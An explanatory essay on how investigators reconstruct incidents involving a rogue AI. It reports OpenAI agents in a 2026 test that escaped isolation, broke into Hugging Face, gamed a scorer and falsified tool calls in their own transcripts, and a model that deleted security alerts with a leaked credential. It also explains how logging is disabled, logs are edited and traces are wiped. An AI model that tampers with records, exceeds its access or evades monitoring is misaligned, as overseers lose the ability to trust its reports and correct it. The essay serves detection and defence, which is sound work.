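# How a rogue AI could hide its traces from incident investigators, and what would expose it

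## How investigators reconstruct an incident and decide that it is over

Digital forensics is the branch of forensic science that collects and interprets data from computers to establish what happened on them. Anti-forensics means destroying, hiding, altering or counterfeiting evidence so that an investigation fails or reaches a false conclusion. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and outside their effective control. It would be a different kind of suspect from the human one that the literature on anti-forensics mostly assumes.

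After a rogue AI escapes control, investigators have to find out what it did and whether any copy of it is still running. Responders to ordinary intrusions also have to check for leftover malware and stolen passwords, but ruling out a remaining threat is harder with an AI system. A model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them, and anyone who can read the file can copy it perfectly. Shutting down the copy that misbehaved therefore doesn't show that no others are running. A surviving instance is a running copy, or stored weights and credentials that could be used to restart one, that remains after responders believe all are gone.

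METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a longer list of questions. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants an investigation to establish which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether it deceived people and whether several instances colluded. Most of that has to come out of records that computers made at the time, and the agent may have had write access to some of them. (In July 2026 OpenAI agents did try to tamper with logs, in that case to trick an automated scorer, as Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports.)

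### What counts as anti-forensics

To give the field a standard vocabulary, Harris (2006) defined anti-forensics as "any attempts to compromise the availability or usefulness of evidence to the forensics process". *SoK* (Schneider, Ramming and colleagues, 2026), a review of 123 publications, lists Harris's four methods as destroying evidence, hiding it, eliminating its source and counterfeiting it.

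Destroying evidence means removing an artifact that already exists. An artifact is any trace that activity leaves on a system, such as a file, a journal entry or data in memory. The most obvious target is a log, a time-ordered record of events that a program or device writes. But deletion tends to leave artifacts of its own. *Anti-forensics* (Conlan, Baggili and Breitinger, 2016) recounts a 2005 test of anti-forensic tools in which every tool had faults that could allow recovery of the data, and every tool left a "fingerprint" that revealed its use. Those particular faults are probably long gone, but investigators still look for leftover data and signs that a deletion tool was used.

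Hidden evidence remains intact, but it is stored where nobody looks or in a form that nobody can read. A later, wider search may still recover it. One example is stolen weights in a storage account that the responders do not know about.

When someone eliminates the source of evidence, for instance by switching off logging beforehand, no record is created and there is nothing to recover, but the gap itself can still be evidence. In *Log for Normal to Find Evil*, Barnhart gives an example from the University of Idaho murders, a case she worked on as a forensic investigator. The suspect had disabled Wi-Fi and powered down fully charged devices. Because this broke with his usual habits, the missing data indicated which hours mattered. That inference required a long record of his habits, and investigators of an AI agent that has run for one afternoon may have nothing comparable.

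Counterfeiting adds or alters evidence to support a false story. It is probably the worst of the four for investigators, because they are likely to accept a plausible false entry, whereas they would look into a missing log. Investigators can expose a counterfeit when a record from a device the forger could not reach contradicts it.

Two other classifications are common. Rogers, also in 2006, divided the field into data hiding, artifact wiping, trail obfuscation, and attacks on the forensic process and its tools. Conlan and colleagues surveyed 308 anti-forensic tools and extended Rogers's scheme with finer subdivisions. According to a summary by Schneider and colleagues, the extended scheme has separate categories for encryption and steganography (concealing data inside other, innocent-looking data). Rogers's list explicitly includes attacks on the examiner's own software, which Harris's definition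 covers but which fit awkwardly into any of his four methods. Harris's list is better for someone reading logs in one respect, because it sorts acts by what happens to the evidence.

These schemes differ on whether a method must be intended to hinder an investigation to count as anti-forensic. Schneider and colleagues count a method only when someone uses it for that purpose, whereas Conlan and colleagues also include tools made for other purposes, such as virtual private networks. The difference matters a lot for AI agents, because an agent that deletes its temporary files as routine cleanup leaves the same gap as one that deletes them to mislead. Human negligence can also leave gaps. Barnhart lists logging that nobody enabled and storage that cost too much among the causes of what she calls "dark periods". A gap alone only gives investigators a reason to ask who could have made it.

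The research also has an uneven spread. Of the 123 publications that Schneider and colleagues analysed, 62 concern data storage, against six on memory, four on networks and three on cloud systems. A rogue AI in a data centre would leave many of its traces in memory, network records and cloud accounts, so the best-studied part of the field is not the part that such a case would lean on most. (Their search ended in July 2024, and newer work may have narrowed the difference.)

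### How one event reaches an analyst

Suppose an AI agent with an ordinary account on a company's server copies a large file to a machine outside the company. Information about the copying passes through a sensor, a local record, a collector and a central store before a person reads it.

No record exists yet when a program reads the disk, data pass through memory and packets leave over the network. The agent can influence what will be recorded, including which account it uses to copy the data. If it has obtained an employee's password, an accurate log will contain the employee's name. The audit trail, the set of records meant to show who did what, when and with what authority, will then be misleading about who copied the data, however well the logs are protected.

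The sensor is whatever turns the action into data. On the server, it is usually a part of the operating system that reports opened files and network connections. Interfering with it normally requires administrator access, which means enough control of a system to change its settings, software and local records. The operating system blocks an ordinary account from changing much beyond its own files, but an administrator can change the operating system itself, including the software that enforces those limits. An agent with administrator access can therefore switch the sensor off or make it skip certain events. A firewall at the edge of the network is a second sensor for the same transfer, and it has its own administrators.

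The server's sensor passes its data to a local record, typically a log file on the same machine. The logging service and any administrator of the server can write to this file. Many systems also let ordinary programs submit entries, so an ordinary account on those systems can add false lines but cannot remove true ones. If the intruder had administrator access to the machine, its local log is weak evidence. The log may well be accurate, but the intruder could have altered it.

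A collector then reads the local log and forwards it. Its output forms part of the telemetry, the live stream of measurements and events that monitoring systems receive from machines. The collector is ordinary software on the server, so an administrator there can stop it or change what it reads. But an intruder who gains administrator access to the server can't use it to alter or delete entries that were already forwarded, which often include those about how the intruder gained that access. Stopping the collector also cuts off the data it was sending, which is why Barnhart wants alerts that fire when data go missing.

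The central store holds records from many machines. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's incident-response guide (SP 800-61), recommends constantly transferring log data to a small number of log servers. Anyone who controls a collector can send false entries to such a store, but they need administrator access to the store itself to change or delete existing entries. If one administrator password opens both the original server and the store, the central copy adds very little protection.

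The analyst comes last, works on a copy, and should not be able to write to the original records. Analysts rarely read raw data. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reader in a modern investigation: tools that follow fixed rules, human examiners, and language models that summarise or interpret. The human may see only what the tools extracted and what the model wrote about it. The analysis produces new records, the findings and the report, and the people who decide whether the incident is over will mostly read those.

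When an incident involves an AI agent, investigators may also have its transcript, a record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs during one run. Usually the software that operates the agent writes the transcript, and the agent cannot edit it afterwards. The tool calls are better evidence than the reasoning, because the software logs them as they happen, while the agent writes the reasoning itself and may not be candid or complete. A transcript can also miss what other programs do. If the agent starts a separate program that copies a file an hour later, the transcript may show the program starting but not the copying.

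An investigator can therefore test any record by asking who could have written to it at the time and whether it matches a record with different writers. The file transfer in the example should appear in the server's log, the firewall's traffic counts, the transcript and perhaps the logs of the machine that received the file. An agent would need write access to all of these to make a false account consistent.

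### What a hash can prove

Investigators need to show that a record has not changed since they collected it, and the standard tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a public mathematical function computes from the data alone. The widely used function SHA-256 turns an input of practically any length into 256 bits, usually displayed as 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the input unpredictably changes about half of those bits. For a sound function of this size, finding other data that match a given hash would take on the order of 2^256 attempts, far more than any conceivable computer could make.

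Forensic examiners hash the evidence when they collect it and analyse a working copy. Anyone can recompute the hash later, and a matching result shows that the data have not changed. Nelson and colleagues ask responders to preserve the integrity and provenance of both the incident data and the records of their own investigation.

A matching hash establishes that the data have not changed since someone computed the hash, but not that they were true at that moment. If an intruder falsifies a log on Monday and an examiner hashes it on Tuesday, the falsified log will verify correctly. The hash also has to be stored where the intruder cannot write, because anyone who can rewrite both the file and the hash can replace the old hash with one that matches the altered file.

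Investigators also use hashes to check the files on a disk against lists of known files. Conlan and colleagues looked up 2,780 hashes from the installation files of anti-forensic tools in the US government's reference library of software, as it stood in 2016, and found only 423 of them, about 15 per cent. A company can search for the hash of its own model weights in the same way. This method finds only exact copies, so an empty result is weak evidence that no copy exists.

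### The stages of a response

The previous edition of the NIST guide, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Nelson and colleagues replaced the cycle because incidents that once took a day or two now often take weeks or months, and the work no longer follows a neat sequence. Their edition is organized around the six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework, though it still uses the older stage names within them. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself.

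Detection ends when someone decides that the suspicious events amount to an incident. The guide places both containment and eradication under its Respond function. Containment keeps the incident from spreading, for example by moving an affected machine to an isolated network. In eradication, responders identify all affected machines and services, then remove every foothold of the intruder by deleting malware, disabling stolen accounts and closing the vulnerabilities that let the intruder in. Recovery then restores normal operation from clean backups or rebuilt systems. Nelson and colleagues think it may be necessary to replace the hardware as well if the intruder is highly sophisticated and its methods are not fully known.

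The last step of recovery is to declare that it has ended, using criteria that the guide leaves each organisation to set. In practice, investigators tend to judge that eradication has worked when searches find nothing and monitoring raises no alerts.

These stages conflict. Nelson and colleagues point out that watching an attacker for longer yields more evidence but also gives the attacker time to gain further access. Quick containment can destroy evidence, because some of it is volatile, meaning that it disappears when a machine loses power or as the machine keeps running. Volatile evidence includes the contents of memory, the list of running programs and the open network connections. The usual rule is to collect evidence in the order in which it would disappear, starting with memory and connections, then disks, then archived logs and backups. The 2025 guide leaves such techniques to other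 documents, on the ground that they change too quickly for a fixed publication.

The rule matters especially for a rogue AI. While a copy is running, its weights, the text it is working on and any decryption keys it uses are in memory, while the disk may hold only an encrypted file. Cutting the power stops that copy, but may also destroy the best evidence of which other machines it was in contact with. Investigators can avoid this loss by isolating the machine from the network and leaving it on, provided that the isolation holds. But software for capturing memory often runs on the suspect machine, under an operating system that an intruder with administrator access may have altered. For a rented virtual machine, investigators can ask the cloud provider to capture the memory from outside, if the machine still exists by then.

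### A wrong history and a false all-clear

Investigators can give a wrong account of what happened or conclude that the intruder is gone when it is not, and they can make either mistake without the other. A team with excellent logs may reconstruct every step the intruder took on forty machines but miss a forty-first where it is still present. A team with almost no logs may rebuild every machine as a precaution and remove the intruder without finding out what it did.

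The two conclusions also need different kinds of evidence. Investigators can base an account of what happened on existing records and check each record against others. The claim that no instance survives covers every place where one could be, including places that never sent a log to anyone, so good records of known machines support it only a little. Nelson and colleagues warn that if an organisation searches only superficially for signs of compromise beyond the known targets, the incident can continue indefinitely on other machines without its knowledge.

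A wrong history and a wrong all-clear also have different consequences. If the history is wrong, the developer may correct the wrong fault and deploy a model that will do the same thing again. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and a false history would make the answer unreliable. If the all-clear is wrong, the harm continues while the people who might notice it return to other work.

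A mistake about when an intrusion began can also make the recovery fail. Suppose an intruder entered on Monday and altered the records so that its first activity appears on Thursday. Responders who believe the records will choose Wednesday's backup, thinking it is clean. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before using them, which may catch the mistake. If it doesn't, restoring the backup will also restore the intruder's access.

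## What AI agents have done to their own records so far

The fullest evidence of AI agents tampering with their own records comes from July 2026. During a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI, agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During the same days, some of them falsified parts of their own transcripts, which investigators later needed to work out what had happened.

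Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the other with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. The reports agree about what the agents were trying to achieve, but seem to disagree about whether any false entry reached a log that OpenAI relies on.

### How the outside investigators worked

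The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The investigators admit that they made some drafting and redaction choices partly to avoid discouraging other developers from letting outsiders in. They stand by their conclusions, and much of what they published is unflattering to OpenAI.

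The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found they could leave messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents used the board, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI models, whose work was often unreliable.

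The investigators would probably have treated all the transcripts as accurate if they had stopped after their second visit. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later estimated that these covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it used a simple search for runs that mentioned the message board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators learned only after receiving this third batch that some of the recorded tool calls were false. An earlier automated search for deception had missed the false calls, and the investigators found most of them with a new search specifically for transcript tampering.

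### Why the agents wanted a false transcript

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program to break into and one specified flaw to use. To prove it has succeeded, the agent must bring back a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects. Some tasks turned out to be impossible. Greenblatt cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into with the specified flaw, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

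Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could calculate the right answer to any task without breaking into anything. According to Greenblatt, an agent that submitted this answer could have got a perfect score.

The agents had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail them if they hadn't used the specified flaw. They put a great deal of work into deceiving this scorer, but OpenAI had set up no such check.

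Because of their mistaken belief, the agents needed transcripts in which they appeared to capture the flag properly, so they had to control what was recorded from then on. An agent that had already seen the calculated flag also had to remove an entry already in the transcript. In Harris's terms, the agents needed to counterfeit evidence and, in many cases, destroy it too. They made real progress on counterfeiting, but the investigators found no case in which an agent managed to remove an earlier entry.

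Besides tampering with transcripts, agents tried to swap the target programs for easier ones and to interfere with the grading. One agent with a large budget acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. More than 15 per cent of these concerned transcript manipulation, a larger share than on the board as a whole, so this agent seems to have been unusually keen on it. Across the dataset, at least 20 per cent of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Greenblatt regards this as an underestimate, because the model that did the counting applied its criteria narrowly. Earlier counts, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50 per cent.

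### What they managed to falsify

Agents that gained control of the virtual machine containing their workspace could make a transcript show a false command or output. Agents falsified tool calls this way in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the set. The true number is probably somewhat higher, since the search missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

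All the falsified calls that the investigators found were small tests. In one, the recorded command should have printed a particular word, but the recorded output was a different word that the agent had chosen as a marker. Anyone who read the command and the output together could see that they didn't match. The investigators found no transcript of an agent falsifying a long series of calls or convincingly faking the capture of a flag.

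This result is still awkward for investigators, because tool calls are normally better evidence than an agent's reasoning, and in these transcripts they were worse. The tool calls contained false entries, while the agents described what they were doing quite openly in their reasoning. A search for manipulated reasoning found no evidence of it.

Greenblatt isn't sure why the agents left their reasoning alone, since a scorer with the full transcript would have read that too. One suggestion is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so the models may have learned that graders don't look at it. If so, investigators had a candid source mainly because the agents didn't expect anyone to use it, and they could lose that source if a later model learns otherwise.

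The tampering also left other evidence. An agent had to prepare the falsification before using it, and the transcript recorded the preparation. The agent could see only the output that the transcript contained, so hiding a command's real result from investigators also hid it from the agent. The experiments were also risky. One agent's run ended about 22 seconds after its first success, probably because it had broken something it needed. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours. Just afterwards, another agent warned the board against a tampering experiment that several volunteers had been running on themselves. The investigators did not confirm that the experiment had stopped those seven, but investigators can look for unexplained clusters of crashes in other cases.

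At least three agents seem to have falsified tool calls independently before 9 July, although the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions and may have the order wrong. On 9 July, one agent posted a packaged version of the technique on the board, and it spread widely as other agents copied it. By the end of that day, at least 30 transcripts contained falsified calls. Over the following days, at least a dozen agents worked on improvements, and nearly a hundred reproduced the results.

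The investigators acknowledge that they could have missed subtler falsification. They doubt there was much of it because they would expect to see intermediate cases between a crude test and a forgery that leaves no evidence of itself, and they found none. That is a reasonable argument about a technique that many agents were developing in the open, but it does less to rule out a single agent that made a large advance late and told nobody. The investigators also saw no messages announcing such an advance, but they did not search for them thoroughly.

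Another of their checks suggests that agents did not commonly hide their posts behind false tool calls, although they designed it to find out whether transcripts were missing. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and attributed six more to agents in the set. Most of those six fell in a stretch that the transcript did not cover. If agents had commonly disguised their posts, the search would have failed much more often. The check provides little evidence about rare tampering, or about actions that never led to a message on the board.

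### What they failed to change

Many agents found logs of their own actions inside their containers, the restricted workspaces they ran in, and discovered that they could edit those logs. OpenAI recorded the actual transcripts through a different mechanism, so these edits did not affect what the investigators read.

Some agents realized that the log they could change was not the authoritative record. One noted in its reasoning that this log was "Not source of truth." Others deleted local files anyway. One of them reasoned, "External scorer likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps." It was right about the scorer, and the real transcript kept recording the attempts. This is about the best outcome possible for an investigator, because the agent tampers only with a copy, and the authoritative record, which it can't reach, shows the tampering.

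Up to 13 July the investigators found no case in which an agent had edited or removed an earlier entry in a real transcript. Some agents tried to provoke faults that would have wiped their recent history, but there is no sign that any succeeded. This second finding is less certain than the first, because a successful attempt might have wiped its own evidence. Similar faults also happened by accident. By one estimate, these removed about 3 to 4 per cent of the record of what the agents did after finding the board, so a missing stretch in one of these transcripts is not in itself suspicious.

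The outside investigation also stopped at 13 July, before the agents gained their deepest access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents took control of a machine underlying the package server and moved from there into other systems. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that they used those credentials to interfere with the monitoring.

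OpenAI's timeline for that day also has an entry at 17:11 for the deletion of workloads and storage volumes that agents had created, followed by the word "cleanup". OpenAI doesn't say who deleted them, and the entry is too short to tell. Responders could have done it, since the first alert had come five hours earlier, but according to the timeline they only began stopping the test runs at 17:37. If an agent did it, it removed artifacts after the fact, which the outside investigators did not find agents doing in the period they examined.

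The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, but says that agents had gained administrator access to the rebuilt package server on 13 July. With that access, they could probably have changed or deleted messages. Greenblatt thinks it unlikely that they altered the board much, because every attempt the investigators saw had failed and the agents had little reason to do it. The investigators had no transcripts from the later period to check this.

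### Two statements about the same logs

The two reports give very different accounts of whether the tampering worked. Greenblatt writes that agents used the technique to alter outputs in the transcripts that the investigators were reading. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

Both statements would be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different log from the transcripts that OpenAI handed over. There is weak evidence against this. The investigators guess that if OpenAI had used a model to check for the specified flaw, it would have given that model the real transcript, like the ones the investigators had. But neither report identifies the logs that OpenAI means.

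OpenAI may instead mean that nobody changed an entry once it was in the log. On this reading its statement is accurate but offers investigators very little reassurance, because an unaltered log that exactly records a false output is still wrong about what the agent did.

The statements may also concern different attempts. OpenAI mentions several ways its models tried to erase or alter their outputs and logs, and the method the outside investigators describe is not clearly among them. OpenAI may also be describing logs that nothing was reading at the time. It ran no scorer that read transcripts in this test, and it says it expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning in training and evaluation runs after the incident.

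The published evidence isn't enough to choose between these readings. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their assignment. OpenAI says their work informed its own analysis, but its report does not discuss the 96 transcripts.

OpenAI could settle the matter fairly easily by checking a known false entry from one of the 96 transcripts against the same moment in the log that its graders and monitors see. If that log contains the real command and output, OpenAI has a more reliable record than the one it gave the investigators, and future investigators should ask for it. If the log contains the false ones, OpenAI's statement is true only in the narrow sense that nobody edited the log afterwards. Until then, it is safer to assume that a transcript can contain false tool calls, because Greenblatt's statement rests on specific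 entries that people have seen, while OpenAI's is a general assurance about a log it does not describe.

### An earlier case of deleted alerts

The July agents have not been shown to have deleted anything from an authoritative log, but an OpenAI model reportedly did so in a test a few months earlier. Moth's *OpenAI's New AI Deleted the Evidence of Its Own Hacking* retells the episode from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the coding model on 5 February.

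In Moth's account, the model set off an alert during a cybersecurity evaluation. It then found a leaked credential in the system's logs and used it to get into the platform that collected security alerts. It deleted the alerts about its own activity and then completed its mission. OpenAI called this "realistic but unintended tradecraft".

If the account is right, the model deleted records from a central log store, which is meant to prevent such tampering, using a working credential that had been left in the logs. Some evidence evidently survived, since OpenAI could describe the deletion. In a real intrusion, investigators could look for the login to the store and for alerts that the original sensor had sent but the store no longer held.

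The episode is harder to interpret than the July tampering. Moth stresses that nobody told the model to cover its tracks, but does not quote the instructions it did receive. If the test rewarded the model for staying undetected, then deleting alerts was a way of doing the assigned task, and the episode shows more about the model's skill than about any inclination to deceive its developer. It is also a single episode, reported second-hand, and none of the model's reasoning is available to examine, a respect in which the July evidence is much better.

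### Capability, propensity and intent

Whether an AI agent can falsify its records, how often it does so, and what it is trying to achieve are separate questions, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. People who cite these cases often treat the three questions as one.

The evidence is strongest on what the agents were capable of. In July 2026, agents could put false tool calls into transcripts that outside investigators later relied on. The evidence does not show that they could rewrite a real transcript after the fact. Nor does it show that they could keep a false story consistent across the transcript, the network records and the logs of other machines, though they hardly tried. The capability also depended on access that OpenAI had not meant to give them, so the finding applies to these models in that environment, with its particular weaknesses.

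The 20 per cent and 7 per cent figures are easy to misread as general measures of propensity, meaning how often agents do something under given conditions. They are shares of the agents that had used the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators studied the ones that were already taking part in a shared effort to cheat. The 96 cases are not independent, since most of those agents were trying out a technique that others had packaged for them. The conditions were also unusual. Many agents had impossible tasks, some had budgets that let them run for days, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it applies to its products.

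OpenAI reports that in later experiments the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. That is encouraging, although the experiments measured break-ins, not falsified records. Less encouragingly, OpenAI also reviewed past training runs and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had both increased during training that contributed to the model behind most of the July activity, partly because such behaviour had earned reward.

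Intent is the hardest to establish, and the main objection to treating July as anti-forensics is about intent. It holds that the agents were reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI classes the behaviour this way. On this view, the agents wanted to pass a test, thought a scorer stood in their way, and tried to fool the scorer. They were not trying to mislead people who might later investigate them. The July tampering might therefore not count as anti-forensics under the definition that Schneider and colleagues use, which requires a purpose of hindering an investigation.

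The evidence supports the objection fairly well on motive. In the cases the investigators saw, whenever an agent gave a reason for manipulating its transcript, it was to trick the automated scorer. Both reports found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The agents' openness in their reasoning also fits this motive, because an agent that expected a human investigator would have had good reason to be more careful.

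Although the agents mostly weren't hiding from people, they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, and a few took steps that could mislead people at the companies they were attacking. One labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics. Greenblatt rates even the clearest of these examples as relatively weak. Another agent, while considering whether to edit its transcript, wondered whether this was ethical and noted that someone could probably detect it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human to the misconduct, but none that did.

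Some of the skills used to fool a scorer would also help fool a human investigator, because making a transcript show a false output is the same act whoever reads it. But the agents expected a scorer that would look for the first appearance of a flag and judge whether the steps before it looked legitimate. A human investigator could also read the reasoning, notice the preparation and compare the transcript with records from other machines. Fooling that investigator would take much more than the agents showed they could do.

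A stronger reply is that scorers and people read the same transcript. The agents wrote their false entries for a scorer that did not exist, and the entries reached human investigators trying to reconstruct an attack. These test entries were too crude to mislead the investigators. A finished forgery made for the same reason might have misled them, even if no agent had thought about an investigation.

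An agent can also learn a skill for one purpose and use it for another. OpenAI describes an agent that, during training, had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a specified time on it. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent gained administrator access to its environment, changed the time there, and was rewarded for it. The agent need not have been trying to deceive anyone, since the task specified the time, but it had practised obtaining administrator access to make a record show a time that the system had not given it.

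The objection matters for predicting what agents will do and for deciding what to fix. If the cause is reward hacking, removing impossible tasks and telling agents truthfully how they will be scored should take away much of the motive. An agent that wanted to escape control would still have its motive. The objection matters much less to an investigator deciding whether to believe a particular transcript. They need to know whether the agent could have written to the record, and some agents were able to do that in July.

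## Deleting and altering logs and other traces

If a suspect could have changed a record, investigators next need to find out whether it did and, if so, what evidence remains. An intruder can turn off logging, delete a log, edit a few of its entries, or wipe other traces of the same activity.

The usual public reference for these acts is ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. For years it grouped everything an intruder does to avoid detection under one heading, Defense Evasion. Version 19, released on 28 April 2026, split that heading into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Under Stealth, the security tools keep running but don't detect the intruder, according to *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), a summary by the security company Positive Technologies. Defense Impairment covers disrupting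 the tools themselves. The split also reorganised the older Impair Defenses technique, according to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, so older statistics and detection rules may not match the current categories.

Stealth and Defense Impairment overlap. MITRE files Indicator Removal, its main entry on removing evidence, under Stealth, although that entry includes changes to logs. Positive Technologies lists altering and deleting logs under Defense Impairment and adds that some techniques belong to both. The distinction is useful to investigators because they can look for a disabled sensor, whereas an edited log may look normal.

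### Preventing a record

On an ordinary server, switching off logging normally takes administrator access. In a cloud account, anyone who can change the account's settings may be able to switch off some of its logging without accessing any of the machines.

Investigators can't recover the missing entries, but they can usually tell when the entries stopped. Switching off a sensor is itself logged, and that entry may reach the central store before the sensor stops. Many sensors also send a regular signal to show that they are working, so the store shows when those signals stopped. A crashed machine or a broken network connection would also stop them. To rule out a crash, investigators can check whether the machine was still running. If the firewall counted traffic from a server during an hour when its sensor sent nothing, the server was up and something had happened to the sensor or its connection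 to the store.

Partial suppression is harder to notice because a sensor that skips only one kind of event keeps sending its regular signals. Investigators can compare the sensor's settings with a saved copy of the approved ones. They can also compare event counts from different systems. If the identity server, which checks passwords, approved thirty logins to a machine on a day when that machine logged none, the machine's log is missing entries.

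An intruder can sometimes avoid a sensor without interfering with it. Mandiant (2026), Google's incident-response company, describes an espionage group that copied virtual machines and read data from the copies without switching them on, so the copies raised no security alerts. To make the copies, the group needed access to the system that manages the virtual machines. If that system keeps its own log, investigators can check it for copies that nobody had a legitimate reason to make.

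### Deleting a log

Deleting a whole log usually takes administrator access to the machine that holds it. Investigators lose that machine's own record of everything before the deletion, including events unrelated to the intruder. But an empty log on a busy server is an obvious sign of trouble, and some systems also record the deletion. When someone clears the security log on a Windows machine, Windows writes a new entry that names the account used. Even if the intruder had stolen that account, investigators learn when the log was cleared and which account to look into.

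What else survives depends mostly on how quickly the machine was forwarding its log. MITRE's *Indicator Removal* (2017, last revised May 2026) recommends sending events automatically to another machine with as little delay as possible. When a log is deleted, investigators lose about five minutes of history at most if the machine forwards entries every five minutes, but they can lose a whole day if the company copies its logs once a night.

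If the intruder also deletes the central copies, as an OpenAI model reportedly did with alerts about its own activity, investigators need records from a third system or a backup of the central store.

### Editing a few entries

MITRE's *Indicator Removal* entry used to describe deleting or modifying artifacts to remove evidence of an intruder's presence. The current wording is narrower and describes intruders who target the artifacts most likely to attract attention and leave enough of the rest for the system to look normal.

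Selectively editing a log takes the same access as deleting it, and the intruder also has to know which entries matter. Investigators lose less information than they would if the whole log were gone, but an edited log can appear complete, so they are less likely to suspect tampering and look for another copy.

A careful reader of the log may still notice the edit. Many logs number their entries, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. Renumbering the later entries would close the gap, but they would no longer match any copy the machine had already forwarded. Many events also come in pairs, so a record of a session closing with no record of it opening suggests a missing entry. A gap of forty seconds is also odd on a server that normally writes several entries a second. None of these signs is conclusive alone, because software faults also lose entries. Cryptographic methods can detect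 an edit much more reliably, but someone has to set them up beforehand.

An intruder can also change an entry instead of removing it, for example by substituting another account's name. This leaves the numbering intact, so investigators need another record to expose the change.

MITRE suggests encrypting log files, both on the machine and in transit, so that intruders can't learn from them. Without reading the entries, an intruder can't tell which ones concern it. It can still delete the whole file, but that is the kind of tampering investigators are most likely to notice. Encryption doesn't help if the decryption key is on the same machine and the intruder has administrator access.

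### Wiping the other artifacts

Even if an intruder edits the log perfectly, the computer usually holds other traces of the same activity. Operating systems and programs keep many records that were not designed for security, such as command histories, lists of recently opened files, saved settings and temporary files. The intruder's own tools are also traces, and MITRE's *File Deletion* notes that intruders may remove these files during the intrusion or in a clean-up afterwards.

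A rogue AI often needs only an ordinary user account to delete traces of its activity. Such an account can normally delete the files it created and its own command history, but deleting or altering the operating system's records requires administrator access. These deletions deprive investigators of detail that logs tend to lack. For example, a log may show that a session took place, but the command history would have shown what the intruder did in it.

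Some intruders also restore the files they replaced. According to MITRE, the attackers in the SolarWinds intrusions, which came to light in 2020, temporarily replaced legitimate programs with their own and then put the originals back. An investigator who hashed one of those programs afterwards would have found only the genuine version.

The investigator's main advantage is that these artifacts are numerous and scattered, and an intruder has to find them all. Many file systems keep a short journal of recent changes for crash recovery, which may still list the names of deleted files. Backups may contain the files themselves. The dates on the remaining files can help place events in order if nobody has altered them. MITRE also lists patterns that monitoring software can look for, such as the deletion of logs or command histories soon after an account gains higher privileges. Watching for these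 patterns can catch a wiping attempt in progress, if the monitoring data leave the machine in time.

### Why a deleted file may still be readable

A deleted file's contents normally stay on the disk until the computer reuses the space. A file system keeps a directory that records where each file's contents are stored. To delete a file, the operating system typically removes its directory entry, which is called unlinking, and marks the space as free. This is much quicker than overwriting the contents. Forensic software can often find the contents by ignoring the directory and reading the disk directly. Data that remain after someone has tried to remove them are called data remanence.

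On a magnetic hard disk, an intruder can prevent this by overwriting the file before deleting it, because the new data go to the same physical place as the old. A solid-state drive (SSD) stores data in flash memory, which it can write one page at a time but erase only in whole blocks, typically of 64 to 256 pages. When a program overwrites part of a file, the drive therefore writes the new version to an empty page and updates an internal map. The operating system can then read only the new version, but the old one stays in the chip until the drive erases its block.

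In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues measured how much data remains after erasure. They filled drives with a recognisable pattern containing serial numbers, which let them trace any fragment to the file and the round of writing it came from. After applying an erasure method, they took the drive apart and read the chips directly, bypassing the drive's own map. Their equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they thought a simpler version would cost as little as $200.

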